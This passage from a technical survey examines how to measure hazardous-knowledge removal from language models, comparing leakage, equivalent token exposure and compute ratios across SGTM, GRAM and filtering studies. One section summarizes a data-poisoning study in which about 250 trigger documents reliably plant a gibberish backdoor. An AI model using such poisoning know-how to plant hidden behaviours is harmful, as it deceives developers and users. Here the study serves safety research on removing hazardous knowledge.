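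### How an error in loss carries over

Every measured loss has some error, and the conversion usually enlarges it. For a curve of the form $L = E + A\,n^{-\alpha}$, the slope is

$$\frac{dL}{dn} = -\alpha A\,n^{-\alpha - 1} = -\frac{\alpha\,(L - E)}{n} ,$$

and rearranging it gives the relative error in the token count for a small error $\Delta L$ in the loss:

$$\frac{|\Delta n|}{n} \approx \frac{|\Delta L|}{\alpha\,(L - E)} .$$

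On the invented curve, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and a loss of 2.0 is 1 nat above the floor, so an error of 0.05 nats, or 2.5 percent of the loss, becomes an error of about 25 percent in tokens. Inverting the curve exactly gives 2.5 million tokens at a loss of 2.05 and 4.1 million at 1.95. The range is lopsided because the curve flattens as the loss falls. The same 0.05-nat error has very different effects elsewhere on the curve.

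| Forget loss | Equivalent exposure | Error by the rule | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 13,000 tokens | 8% | 12,000 to 14,000 |
| 2.0 | 3.2 million | 25% | 2.5 to 4.1 million |
| 1.5 | 102 million | 50% | 64 to 173 million |
| 1.2 | 10 billion | 125% | 3.3 to 42 billion |

The conversion is more precise when the loss is high, which suits measuring removal because a method that works leaves the loss high. If a method hardly works, the loss stays near the floor, where the estimate can be several times too high or too low. Hernandez and colleagues had the same problem with large Python datasets. Their loss curves nearly overlapped there, so small variations in performance could change the estimate a lot, and their power law no longer fitted.

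The exponent affects the size of the error as much as the distance from the floor does. Barnett's fitted values of $\beta$, which corresponds to $\alpha$ in the error rule, range from 0.059 for mathematics papers to 0.228 for the genome of a house cat. An error in the loss equal to one percent of the distance from the floor would become an error in the amount of data of about 17 percent for the papers and about 4 percent for the genome. The floor can also be hard to estimate precisely. Barnett's 95 percent interval for the fictional encyclopedia's floor runs from 0.05 to 0.81, so a developer who fits a curve may also be unsure how large the error is.

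Very close to zero exposure, the rule understates the relative error. A pure power law rises without limit as $n$ approaches zero, but a model that has read no forget text has a finite loss. Adding a shift $n_0$, as Roland and colleagues do for steps, gives $L = E + A\,(n + n_0)^{-\alpha}$ and multiplies the relative error by $(n + n_0)/n$. With a shift of 1,024 tokens, the invented curve starts at a loss of 6. A treated model with a loss of 5.9 then has an equivalent exposure of about 110 tokens, and an error of 0.05 nats moves the answer to about 50 or 170. The relative error is large, but the difference between retaining the equivalent of 50 and 170 tokens of virology doesn't matter in practice, so an upper limit is more useful than an estimate when removal is nearly perfect.

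Chang and colleagues tested their scale on models whose dataset sizes they knew. They left out some of the single-language models, fitted the curves to the rest, and estimated the omitted models' dataset sizes from their performance. The typical error was 0.32 to 0.34 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of a little over two. This was a hard test because each estimate had to extrapolate at least tenfold beyond the models used to fit the curve.

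### A separate curve for each model size

Larger models usually learn more from the same text, so each model size needs its own calibration curve. Suppose a larger model follows a second invented curve, $L(n) = 1 + 15\,n^{-0.2}$. This model reaches a loss of 2.0 after $15^5$ tokens, or about 760,000, while the smaller model needed 3.2 million. A developer who used the smaller model's curve for the larger model would overstate the larger model's equivalent exposure about fourfold.

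A given token count also corresponds to more capability in a larger model. After training on a million tokens of forget text, the smaller invented model has a loss of 2.26 and the larger one 1.95. If a developer kept the equivalent exposure to virology at a million tokens while its models grew, each generation it released would therefore be more capable in virology than the last.

A fixed correction factor probably can't convert the token count for one model size into the token count for another. In the study by Chang and colleagues, three model sizes performed about equally well when trained on a million tokens of text, and additional data mainly helped the larger ones. The ratio between the token counts of two sizes would therefore change as the amount of data grows.

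The starting point of the curve can also move, because larger models learn more from related text. In the law that Hernandez and colleagues fitted, a tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the effective data transferred by 2.4, about as much as a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data. They extrapolated the law to a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and estimated that text pretraining with practically no Python fine-tuning would be equivalent to training from scratch on 370 million characters of Python. They call this estimate speculative because GPT-3 is two orders of magnitude larger than their largest model. If virology behaves similarly, a larger perfectly filtered model would have a lower loss on virology text than a smaller one, although the equivalent exposure of both would be zero.

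Token counts are still useful for comparing models of different sizes, provided that each model has its own curve. Chang and colleagues adopted them partly because the same gain in log-likelihood is probably harder to achieve in a larger model, so equal gains at two sizes would hide a difference that a token count shows. Roland and colleagues make the same argument for compute. Leakage is a share of the forget text each model saw. It can therefore show whether a removal method works better or worse as models grow, but not whether the larger model is safer, because that model may learn more from the same share of the same text.

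### Exposure in research on memorization

"Exposure" already has another meaning in research on whether models memorize individual strings, such as a password in the training data. Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, set out the definition that Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2019. Researchers plant a random string, called a canary, in the training data. They generate $m$ more strings in the same way, keep them out of training, and rank the canary's loss among theirs. Its exposure is

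$$\log_2 m - \log_2(\text{rank}) .$$

With 1,024 comparison strings, a canary with the lowest loss has an exposure of 10 bits. One in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1 bit, the value to expect if the model has not memorized it.

Baluta and colleagues adapt this measure to unlearning. Their generalized exposure replaces the rank with a smoother score and compares the unlearned model with a reference model that was never trained on the forget set, so the value is zero when there is no memorization. Training such a reference model may take too much compute, so they also propose estimating its score from the scores that the original model assigns to similar strings it was never trained on.

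Unlike these measures, which apply to particular strings, equivalent exposure applies to a whole domain. A model could learn the facts in a virology textbook from other books without memorizing any of the textbook's sentences. It would then have low exposure in Carlini's sense on each sentence, but its equivalent exposure to virology could be many millions of tokens.

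## Experiments that count equivalent forget tokens

Only one experiment seems to have measured equivalent exposure for a removal method. Shilov and colleagues used their bilingual children's stories, with Spanish as the forget set and English as the retain set, to measure how much a model still learns from unlabelled forget text under SGTM. This method trains reserved parameters on the labelled forget text and then deletes those parameters. Their largest model learned about as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would learn from one million.

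### From 144 million tokens to 965,000

The researchers trained their largest model, which has 64 million parameters, for one pass through about 1.2 billion tokens, 61 percent of them Spanish. They knew the language of every story, so they could choose how many labels to hide. They put a chosen share of the Spanish stories in the unlabelled pool, together with most of the English ones, and trained with SGTM on the whole collection. For the calibration curve, they trained ordinary models of the same size on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish.

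They define leakage as

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{|F_{\text{ord}}|}{|F_{\text{unl}}|} \quad \text{such that} \quad \ell(\theta_{\text{ord}}) = \ell(\theta_{\text{SGTM}}) ,$$

where $F_{\text{ord}}$ is the forget text in an ordinary run with the same retain data, $F_{\text{unl}}$ is the unlabelled forget text in the SGTM run, and $\ell$ is the forget loss of each finished model. The numerator is the equivalent exposure. The denominator leaves out the labelled forget text, although SGTM trains on that too.

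With 20 percent of the Spanish labels hidden, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. Its forget loss matched that of an ordinary model given 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.007. At the average length of a Spanish story, 965,000 tokens is roughly 2,800 stories out of 2.1 million. Leakage in the largest model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40 percent of the labels were hidden. At 40 percent, that range is equivalent to training an ordinary model on 1.4 to 5.7 million Spanish tokens.

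Linear interpolation between reference models may make these figures slightly too high, because a loss curve lies below the straight line between any two of its points. With the earlier invented curve, $L(n) = 1 + 20\,n^{-0.2}$, and reference models at 500,000 and 2 million tokens, interpolation would give 1.3 million tokens for a model with a true exposure of 1 million.

Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model is an ordinary model trained on whatever the filter missed. With the same missing labels, a filter would therefore have leaked about 150 times as much as SGTM. To match SGTM's 965,000 tokens, a filter could miss only 0.13 percent of the Spanish text, far less than the 2 percent of hazardous documents that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier misses.

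SGTM has this advantage only where labels are missing. If every label is correct, the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero, and SGTM can at best equal the filter. A developer can also make a filter stricter, which makes it miss less forget text but discard more harmless text. A filter that misses 100,000 tokens leaves less capability behind than the SGTM run above, even though the filter's leakage is 1 and SGTM's is 0.007.

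Leakage also doesn't measure how much the method raises loss on the retain set. With 1 percent of the Spanish labels hidden, SGTM's final English loss was about the same as the corresponding filtered model's after 80 percent of its training. Some of SGTM's higher Spanish loss may therefore come from the model being slightly worse at predicting stories in any language.

### How much deletion could distort the figure

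The leakage experiment uses raw losses, without the logit-bias correction for the effects of deletion. During SGTM training, the reserved parameters are off for labelled English text but always on for Spanish text, whether or not it is labelled. The model therefore never trains on Spanish without these parameters, so its raw loss on Spanish may rise after they are deleted for that reason as well as from a lack of knowledge.

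A related method has shown some evidence of this kind of damage. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used gradient masks to confine repeated passages to a set of neurons and then removed those neurons. This raised the loss on held-out text, and the model became more sensitive to the removal as training went on. SGTM's training on English with the reserved parameters off should prevent this damage for English, but nothing comparable protects the Spanish loss.

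Even a modest inflation of the loss would change the estimated leakage considerably. On the invented curve, a loss of 2.27 corresponds to an exposure of 965,000 tokens. If the deletion itself caused 0.2 nats of that loss, the true exposure would be 2.3 million tokens and the leakage 0.016. If it caused 0.5 nats, the exposure would be nearly 12 million tokens and the leakage 0.08. The real curve may be steeper or flatter, so these numbers only illustrate how sensitive the leakage estimate is.

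SGTM's lead over filtering doesn't depend on the missing correction. In a separate comparison on the same stories, with corrected losses, SGTM removed more Spanish ability than filtering did at every non-zero share of hidden labels. Without the correction, it's unclear whether the leakage is under one percent or several percent. Applying it to the treated model and all the reference models would largely settle this, and fitting one number per vocabulary token takes little compute compared with training the models.

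A filtered model's loss is a partial check here, as it was for RMU. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) uses it as a limit and stops unlearning soon after forget loss passes it. A badly inflated loss in the leakage experiment would exceed the same limit, but even a loss well below the limit could be partly due to the deletion.

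### Why leakage fell as the models grew

Shilov and colleagues repeated the measurement at four model sizes, increasing the training data in proportion, and found that larger models leaked less at every share of hidden labels. They consider this encouraging for much larger models. But the models' composition also changed as they grew. The shares in this table are calculated from the models' published dimensions.

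| Parameters | Reserved hidden units per block | Embedding table, share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 64 of 512 (12.5%) | 83% |
| 18 million | 64 of 1,024 (6.3%) | 72% |
| 34 million | 64 of 1,536 (4.2%) | 57% |
| 64 million | 64 of 2,048 (3.1%) | 40% |

The deletion removes a smaller share of the hidden units in larger models, but this probably doesn't explain why their leakage is lower. Losing an eighth of its hidden units should damage the smallest model most, which would raise its Spanish loss and make its leakage look low, yet its leakage was the highest. The effect of keeping the reserved share constant is unknown. Roland and colleagues held each removable module near 10 percent of the feed-forward layer in models of up to 5 billion parameters. However, they gave those models complete labels, so the runs don't measure leakage from unlabelled text.

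The embedding table is a more serious complication. It stores the list of numbers that represents each token at the network's input, and these models also use it to score the next token. In most of the network, labelled Spanish text can change only the reserved parameters, but the researchers let it change the embeddings too, because many Spanish tokens don't occur in the English stories. The deletion leaves the table in place, so anything the table learns from labelled Spanish adds to the numerator of the leakage but not to the denominator.

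In the smallest model, this table holds five sixths of the parameters, and the blocks that SGTM acts on hold only about 1.2 million. Part of the fall in leakage may come from the table's share shrinking as models grow. If so, the trend would weaken once the table is a small part of the model. Measuring the equivalent exposure with no labels hidden would show how much Spanish survives from labelled text alone.

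### What the ratio hides

Leakage can fall while equivalent exposure rises. Judging by the number of training steps, the smallest model trained on about an eighth as much text as the largest. Hiding 20 percent of the labels would then have given it about 17 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, compared with 144 million for the largest model. The smallest model would have needed a leakage of 0.056 to match the largest model's equivalent exposure. If its leakage was below 0.056, the largest model had higher equivalent exposure despite its lower leakage.

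Developers can use the ratio to choose a removal method for a given corpus, because the same labels would be missing for both methods. To decide whether to release a model, they need the count, because the model's usefulness to a would-be weapon-maker depends on how much it learned, regardless of how much more it could have learned.

Research on data poisoning gives one reason to take the token count seriously. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with a few documents in which a trigger phrase comes before gibberish. With 250 of these documents, about 420,000 tokens, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. With 100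 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents' share of the training tokens fell more than twentyfold, from 0.0035 percent for the 600-million-parameter model to 0.00016 percent for the largest, without stopping the attack.

Shilov and colleagues cite this result as a problem for filtering. If a fixed number of missed documents is enough to influence a model, a filter has to miss a smaller share as the corpus grows. The argument also applies to SGTM. If the corpus grows tenfold and the classifier keeps missing the same share of the forget text, leakage has to fall tenfold to keep the equivalent exposure constant.

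The result may not carry over from backdoors to knowledge. Shilov and colleagues describe it as covering "malicious or mislabeled samples", but Souly and colleagues tested only malicious ones. Those documents all contain the same simple association, whereas 250 missed virology papers would mostly contain different facts, few of them repeated. Even for backdoors, the effect depends on more than the number of samples. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned samples into each training batch, the model needed more of them in total, perhaps because it has to learn the behaviour over a certain number of successive updates.

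### Spanish is an easy case

Almost any few words of a Spanish sentence are enough to recognize it as Spanish, and it shares little vocabulary or grammar with the English around it. This should make it easy for the reserved parameters to pick up unlabelled Spanish. They also have plenty of labelled Spanish to learn from, with 574 million tokens even when 20 percent of the labels are hidden. In Roland and colleagues' more realistic mixture, virology makes up only 0.25 percent of the training text.

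A scientific field overlaps much more with its neighbours. Wybitul and colleagues trained six models on Wikipedia with biology as the forget set and varied how much of the training used SGTM. They kept the reserved parameters because they wanted models that separated biology from other knowledge to different degrees. SGTM separated the model's representations of biology from those of medicine, chemistry and the environment only about two thirds as much as from those of unrelated subjects.

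They then applied three unlearning methods to all six models. Under two of the methods, raising forget loss by 0.4 nats reduced retain-set performance about a quarter as much in the most separated models as in the model trained without SGTM. Under the third, the reductions differed by a factor of only 1.3, and the error margins overlapped. These experiments measure the side effects of unlearning, so they don't show how much leakage to expect for biology, but they suggest that results will be better for a cleanly separated domain than for an entangled one.

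The hidden labels also made the test easier for SGTM than real use would be. The researchers hid labels on Spanish stories that were no harder to recognize than the rest, whereas a real classifier tends to miss unusual text. The reserved parameters may also fail to respond to that text, so that more of what the model learns from it ends up in the parameters that are kept. SGTM would then tend to fail on the same text as the classifier, and leakage would be higher on missed text than on a typical sample.

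Shilov and colleagues test SGTM on realistic labels in their Wikipedia experiment, where articles on other subjects contain some biology. But nobody knows how many tokens of biology those articles contain, and leakage can't be calculated without that number as its denominator. They could still have reported an equivalent exposure, which needs only the reference models, but they converted the loss into training compute instead.

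### Later work on removal

No one seems to have replicated the 2026 leakage experiment, and no other removal study seems to report an equivalent token count. Rathi and Radford cite Shilov and colleagues, but for their conversion of loss into compute.

Roland and colleagues ran the closest later test, removing half of the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. The forget domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They report a compute ratio, the fraction of an untreated model's training compute at which that model reaches the treated model's loss. On the forget domains, the ratio was 0.60 for their modular method and 0.85 for filtering. The advantage under missing labels therefore also appears in real technical fields, although a compute ratio can't be compared with a leakage of 0.007. Their data proportions imply that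 each domain had about 10 million unlabelled tokens. This count is the denominator of a leakage figure, so they lacked only the reference models needed to calculate one.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts selective gradient masking to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel subnetworks, or experts. Text labelled as hazardous updates only the router and a removable group of experts. The embeddings stay frozen, so this text can't affect the surviving parameters through them, as labelled Spanish did. The router can't send text labelled as general to the removable experts, so hazardous text mislabelled as general would train the experts that remain, much as it would if filtering missed it. This design should therefore be more sensitive to missed labels than SGTM.

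*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use domain labels. It assigns each source, such as a Wikipedia article, its own combination of neurons from a shared pool. Each article activates its own combination of 100 of the 8,000 neurons in the pool, plus 500 neurons that every article uses. Facts found only in one article tend to be stored in its combination, and switching that combination off removes them. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model this way on about 6 million articles.

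They evaluated removal mainly with a truth ratio, the probability the model gives to the correct answer divided by its average probability for plausible wrong answers. They also compared the result with a model retrained without the source. In a second experiment, they treated the Harry Potter books as one source. After removal, the model's loss on the books matched that of a model that had never trained on them. That never-trained model is the zero point of a calibration curve, so the match implies an equivalent exposure close to zero, and no other reference models are needed to show this.

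A token count would have been more informative where the match with the retrained model was imperfect. When Ghosal and colleagues made the pool smaller, so that different articles shared more neurons, the model kept slightly more of a removed article than the retrained model could infer. They also call this leakage, but they measure it as a gap in truth ratio, which doesn't show how much of the article's text the model would have had to read to know as much.

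## Experiments that convert loss into training compute

Other experiments convert forget loss into training compute instead of forget tokens. They compare the treated model with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data, and find how much compute the baseline had used when it reached the same forget loss. That amount, divided by the compute of the full baseline run, is the compute ratio $r$. Roland and colleagues report the ratio itself, Shilov and colleagues report a penalty, and Rathi and Radford report a slowdown:

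$$\text{compute penalty} = 1 - r, \qquad \text{compute slowdown} = \frac{1}{r} .$$

A treated model that matches a baseline trained with a quarter as much compute has a ratio of 0.25, a penalty of 75 percent and a slowdown of 4.

Under the scaling law $\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta}$, a treated model whose loss is $k$ times the baseline's has a slowdown of $k^{1/\beta}$, so small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) quotes an exponent of 0.050 from early research on how language models scale. With that exponent, a loss 1 percent above the baseline's gives a slowdown of 1.2, 26 percent above gives 100, and 56 percent above gives about 7,000. A 1 percent error in the loss changes the slowdown by about 20 percent.

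### Biology on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues converted loss into training compute for their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models. Biology, the forget set, makes up 3.7 percent of all tokens. They compared SGTM, after deleting its reserved parameters, with two filters. The weak filter drops the articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier labels as biology. The strict filter also drops articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Both filtered models train for as many steps as the baseline, so they get more of the remaining text.

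For the baseline curve, the researchers trained ordinary models with 34, 64, 125 and 254 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. They then fitted the scaling law separately to the losses on three groups of test articles, which gave these compute penalties.

| Test articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
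| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

On biology, the penalties look nearly equal, and Shilov and colleagues describe SGTM's lead as slight. The lead looks large when the same figures are expressed as slowdowns, which are 20 for the weak filter, 25 for the strict one and 100 for SGTM. Its exact size is uncertain, because a penalty that rounds to 99 percent can mean a slowdown anywhere from 67 to 200. SGTM's result also lies just beyond the measured part of the curve, since the smallest baseline used about 1/56 of the largest baseline's compute.

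Along this curve, training text grows in proportion to parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size. One percent of the compute is enough to train a model with a tenth of the parameters on a tenth of the text. After the deletion, the SGTM model therefore predicts biology articles about as well as an ordinary model with 25 million parameters, and the weakly filtered model does about as well as one with 57 million.

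SGTM's extra removal also weakens the model in neighbouring fields, where its penalty is more than five times the weak filter's. This penalty is still well below the strict filter's, because SGTM trains on the medicine and chemistry articles that the strict filter discards. The weak filter also keeps those articles, but it has a 7 percent penalty because the biology text it removes would have helped the model with medicine.

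The figures for general knowledge are less certain. The filters have negative penalties because they replace biology with other text, but the weak filter replaces only 3.7 percent of the tokens, yet its gain is equivalent to 10 percent more compute. With an exponent of 0.05, a 0.3 percent difference in loss accounts for the gap between 4 and 10 percent. SGTM's penalty of 5 percent, which the paper elsewhere gives as 6 percent, corresponds to a difference in loss of about the same size.

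Much of SGTM's effect on biology is present before the reserved parameters are deleted. The model's biology penalty is already 85 percent at that point, because labelled biology text trains only this small part of the network. This matters to a developer who wants to offer the model to vetted biologists with those parameters intact. Shilov and colleagues found that letting biology text update more of the network made the intact model much better at biology, and that deletion still removed most of the ability.

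### A 7,000-fold slowdown in medicine

Rathi and Radford made the same conversion with larger models and got a much larger figure. They trained compute-optimal models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text, either unfiltered or with the medical content filtered out. They plotted the logarithm of the baseline models' medical loss against the logarithm of compute, joined the points with straight lines, and read off the compute at which the baseline would match each filtered model's loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 times for document filtering and over 7,000 times for token removal. The formula in the paper's appendix divides the matching baseline's compute by the filtered model's. This gives the ratio $r$, whereas the published slowdowns are $1/r$.

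Medical text is spread widely through the corpus, which helps explain the gap between the two filters. The token classifier finds at least one medical token in 77 percent of the documents, but the document classifier flags only 18 percent of them. The model therefore still trains on some medical text in most of the documents that the document filter keeps.

The figure of 7,000 appears to lie outside the range of the baseline models. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest used about 890 times as much compute as the smallest. Excluding the embedding table from the parameter count raises this ratio to about 2,800, still below 7,000. With the embedding table included, the matching baseline would have about 22 million parameters, roughly a third as many as the smallest model in the series. The paper describes its method as interpolation and doesn't mention extending the line beyond the baselines.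 Its list of architectures includes a 13-million-parameter model, which would be small enough to bring the figure within range, but the text mentions that size only in connection with classifiers.

If Rathi and Radford did extend the line, they probably overstated the slowdown a little. A loss curve with a floor becomes steeper towards low compute on a log-log plot, so the real curve would reach the filtered model's loss at a higher compute than the line does. Such a small model also may not follow the trend, because with this vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the embedding table would take up more than nine tenths of its 22 million parameters.

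The medical loss may be inflated too. Under token removal, medical tokens are almost never the correct answer during training, so training lowers their probability. The logit bias that Shilov and colleagues use might undo part of this effect, but Rathi and Radford report no such correction. At the token-removal model's loss of about 3.6 nats, and with an exponent of 0.05, an inflation of 0.2 nats would turn a true slowdown of about 2,200-fold into 7,000-fold. Token removal very likely still removes more than document filtering, because its model also gave worse answers to open medical questions, but how much more is much less certain.

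The slowdown also depends on the size of the model. Rathi and Radford found that both filters became more effective as models grew, because the filtered models' medical loss fell more slowly with compute than the baseline's. Suppose the baseline's loss falls as $C^{-\beta_b}$ and the filtered model's as $C^{-\beta_f}$, with $\beta_f$ smaller than $\beta_b$. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$\text{slowdown} \propto C^{\,1 - \beta_f / \beta_b} .$$

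If $\beta_f$ is half of $\beta_b$, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the slowdown tenfold. The figure of 7,000 therefore applies to token removal in a compute-optimal model with 1.8 billion parameters, and the same filter would cause a smaller slowdown in a smaller model.

Rathi and Radford also used the measure to compare variants of their filter in models of up to 521 million parameters. When they flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, the first few errors sharply reduced the slowdown and further errors had less effect. Starting to filter only after 40 percent of training made the filter about ten times less effective. These comparisons are easier to trust than the headline figure because they share a baseline, a test set and a range of model sizes.

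### Ratios from a single baseline run

Roland and colleagues compare the treated model with earlier checkpoints of one baseline model of the same size. A ratio of 0.5 means that the baseline reached the treated model's loss halfway through its training. They developed the measure for their modular method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

The researchers first tested GRAM on children's stories sorted into 48 topics, four of which were removable domains. The models had 26 million parameters. For comparison, they trained separate filtered models, applied an unlearning method called MaxEnt, and trained DEMix, an older modular design without a shared core.

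| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

DEMix has by far the lowest ratio on the removed topics, but only because it learned little about any topic. Each of its modules had to learn the basics of the language separately, some from very little text. A low ratio on the removed topics is evidence of removal only if the model's other ratios stay high.

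GRAM can also trade weaker removal for better performance elsewhere by raising the probability that text from a removable domain updates the shared core. In a separate test on the stories, raising this probability from zero to one increased the ratio for general stories from 0.90 to 0.97 and for retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04. The ratio for removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89.

The main experiment used 800-million-parameter models, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each of four specialist domains, including virology. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on general text, retained domains and removed domains. Switching the virology module back on raised GRAM's virology ratio to 0.98, and switching it on partially gave values in between. The ratio on general text hardly changed.

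The paper plots the removed-domain ratios for these models but doesn't list the values. In a smaller comparison with 200-million-parameter models, the ratio was 0.69 for GRAM and 0.61 for a method that trains a small set of add-on weights for each domain on top of a filtered model. Roland and colleagues used a different design, a mixture of experts, in an earlier version of the paper, and its abstract gives a compute efficiency of 30 percent on removed capabilities in realistic data.

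In the test with half of the labels missing, the ratio on the removed domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, with error margins of only about 0.01. The researchers made GRAM's modules much smaller for this test because they found this necessary for good performance. GRAM removed more capability than filtering but did slightly worse on general text, where its ratio was 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering.

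These ratios also depend on how the baseline was trained. Training often sums the gradients from several small batches before each update, and these batches can come from a single type of text or from a mixture. Roland and colleagues trained an ordinary 200-million-parameter model both ways on all the data. Measured against the mixed version, the unmixed version had a ratio of 0.76 on the specialist domains, a 24 percent penalty even though nothing had been removed from the model.

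### Why a common scale does not give a ranking

The results from all three studies can be put on one scale.

| Treated model | Forget domain | Ratio | Penalty | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token removal, 1.8 billion parameters | Medicine | 0.00014 | 99.99% | 7,000 |
| Document filter, 1.8 billion | Medicine | 0.03 | 97% | 30 |
| SGTM, 254 million | Biology | 0.01 | 99% | 100 |
| Weak filter, 254 million | Biology | 0.05 | 95% | 20 |
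| GRAM, 400 million, half the labels | Four specialist domains | 0.60 | 40% | 1.7 |
| Filter, 400 million, half the labels | Four specialist domains | 0.85 | 15% | 1.2 |

Differences between the experiments could explain most of why token removal appears thousands of times more effective than GRAM. Missing labels are a handicap in the last two rows. Even with complete labels, the amount of forget text in the corpus would affect the ratio. Biology makes up 3.7 percent of the Wikipedia tokens, while each of GRAM's domains makes up 0.25 percent of its corpus. The share is probably higher than either in the medical experiment, since 18 percent of the documents count as medical. A baseline that trains on more forget text becomes better at predicting it, so a model trained without that text falls further behind. The same perfect filter could therefore produce a large slowdown in medicine and a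 small one in virology.

The test texts also differ. Rathi and Radford removed the non-medical tokens from their medical test articles, so their forget loss mainly covers the words that a filtered model should find hard. Shilov and colleagues averaged the loss over every token in a biology article, including ordinary words, which makes the rise in loss smaller. With an exponent of 0.05, even a slightly smaller rise greatly reduces the slowdown.

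The baselines also measure compute in different ways. Shilov and colleagues, like Rathi and Radford, match the treated model to a smaller model that has finished its training, while Roland and colleagues match it to a full-size model that has not. A small finished model reaches a modest level of performance with less compute than a large unfinished one, so a series of finished models gives a larger slowdown for the same loss. The Chinchilla formula for loss gives a rough idea of the difference. With equal exponents $\alpha$ for parameters and data, a fraction $q$ of the compute in a series of finished models gives the same loss as a fraction $r$ of a single run when

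$$q^{-\alpha/2} = \frac{1 + r^{-\alpha}}{2} .$$

For an exponent of 0.35, a slowdown of 7,000 in a series corresponds to about 440 in a single run, and a slowdown of 100 corresponds to about 35. These estimates are rough because the formula was fitted to general text and ignores changes in the learning rate during training. By these estimates, the choice of baseline alone can change a slowdown by a factor of 16.

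Each study allows comparisons between its own methods. SGTM removed more biology than either filter, token removal removed more medicine than document filtering, and GRAM was more robust to missing labels than filtering. Comparing SGTM with token removal would require training models with each method on the same corpus and testing them on the same text.

### Why compute is not data

A compute ratio of 0.60 doesn't mean that the model retains 60 percent of the forget data. A baseline stopped at 60 percent of its run has trained on only 60 percent of both the forget text and the general text. The treated model has trained on roughly all of the general text, which also helps it predict forget text. Equivalent exposure avoids this problem because its reference models all train on the whole retain set.

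The two measures differed widely in Roland and colleagues' experiment with missing labels. Each domain had about 20 million tokens, and the filter let the unlabelled half through, so the filtered model's equivalent exposure was about 10 million tokens. The baseline reached the same loss only at 85 percent of its run, after training on about 17 million tokens from each domain. Treating that 85 percent as the share of the data the filtered model saw would therefore overstate its exposure by 70 percent.

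For GRAM, the same reading would give 12 million tokens, which is too high. GRAM's forget loss was higher than that of the filtered model with 10 million unlabelled tokens in each domain, so its equivalent exposure must be below 10 million. The experiment doesn't show how far below, because the researchers trained no reference models with less forget text.

In a series of finished models, a baseline's share of the data differs from its share of the compute, even before accounting for general text. Compute grows with the square of the amount of text, so a baseline with a fraction $r$ of the compute has trained on a fraction $\sqrt{r}$ of the data. The ordinary model that matches SGTM on biology is a tenth of the SGTM model's size and used 1 percent of the compute, but it trained on a tenth of the text, which would include about 19 million tokens of biology.

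That doesn't make SGTM's equivalent exposure 19 million tokens. The weakly filtered model is close to a reference model trained on no biology articles, and its biology loss is lower than SGTM's. On a calibration curve built from the labelled articles, SGTM's loss would therefore be above the starting point, so SGTM would have no equivalent exposure. To get a token count, the researchers would first have to remove the stray biology from the other articles in the reference models' training data. The compute curve doesn't need this step because it extends to much weaker models, which have also learned less about everything else.

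The two measures also have different zero points. A perfectly filtered model has an equivalent exposure of zero, but its compute ratio is above zero because its knowledge of grammar, common words and related subjects helps it predict forget text. In the experiment with children's stories, filtered models that had never trained on the removed topics still had an average ratio of 0.78, because a story about aliens uses mostly the same words as any other story.

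Roland and colleagues describe the ideal model as one with a ratio of zero on every removed domain. No model that can read the language could reach that ideal, so a more realistic target is the ratio of a filtered model with complete labels. GRAM's ratio of 0.77 on the stories is about as good as never training on those topics, though it would look like poor removal against a target of zero. A developer who publishes a compute ratio should publish the filtered model's ratio next to it. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a ratio is high because the removal method is weak or because a model can learn much of the domain from general text.

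### Larger models know more even when the ratio falls

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and increased the training text in proportion. As the models grew, the ratio on removed domains fell similarly for filtering and for the add-on weights. They suggest that a small baseline improves on virology text mainly by learning how language works in general, which a filtered model can learn equally well from other text. A larger baseline has already learned most of that, so more of its improvement comes from learning virology, which the filtered model can't learn.

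The evidence for the trend is weaker at the two largest model sizes, because each had only one run. The researchers also changed how GRAM combined batches for the 5-billion-parameter model. This change probably doesn't explain the trend on removed domains, since at 200 million parameters it moved GRAM's forget ratio only from 0.70 to 0.69.

Although the ratio falls as models get larger, the larger models are still better at the removed capabilities in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues point out in a post accompanying the paper. The ratio compares each model with a baseline of the same size, and that baseline also improves as size increases. The 5-billion-parameter model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest and trains on about 100 times as much text, so training it takes about 10,000 times as much compute.

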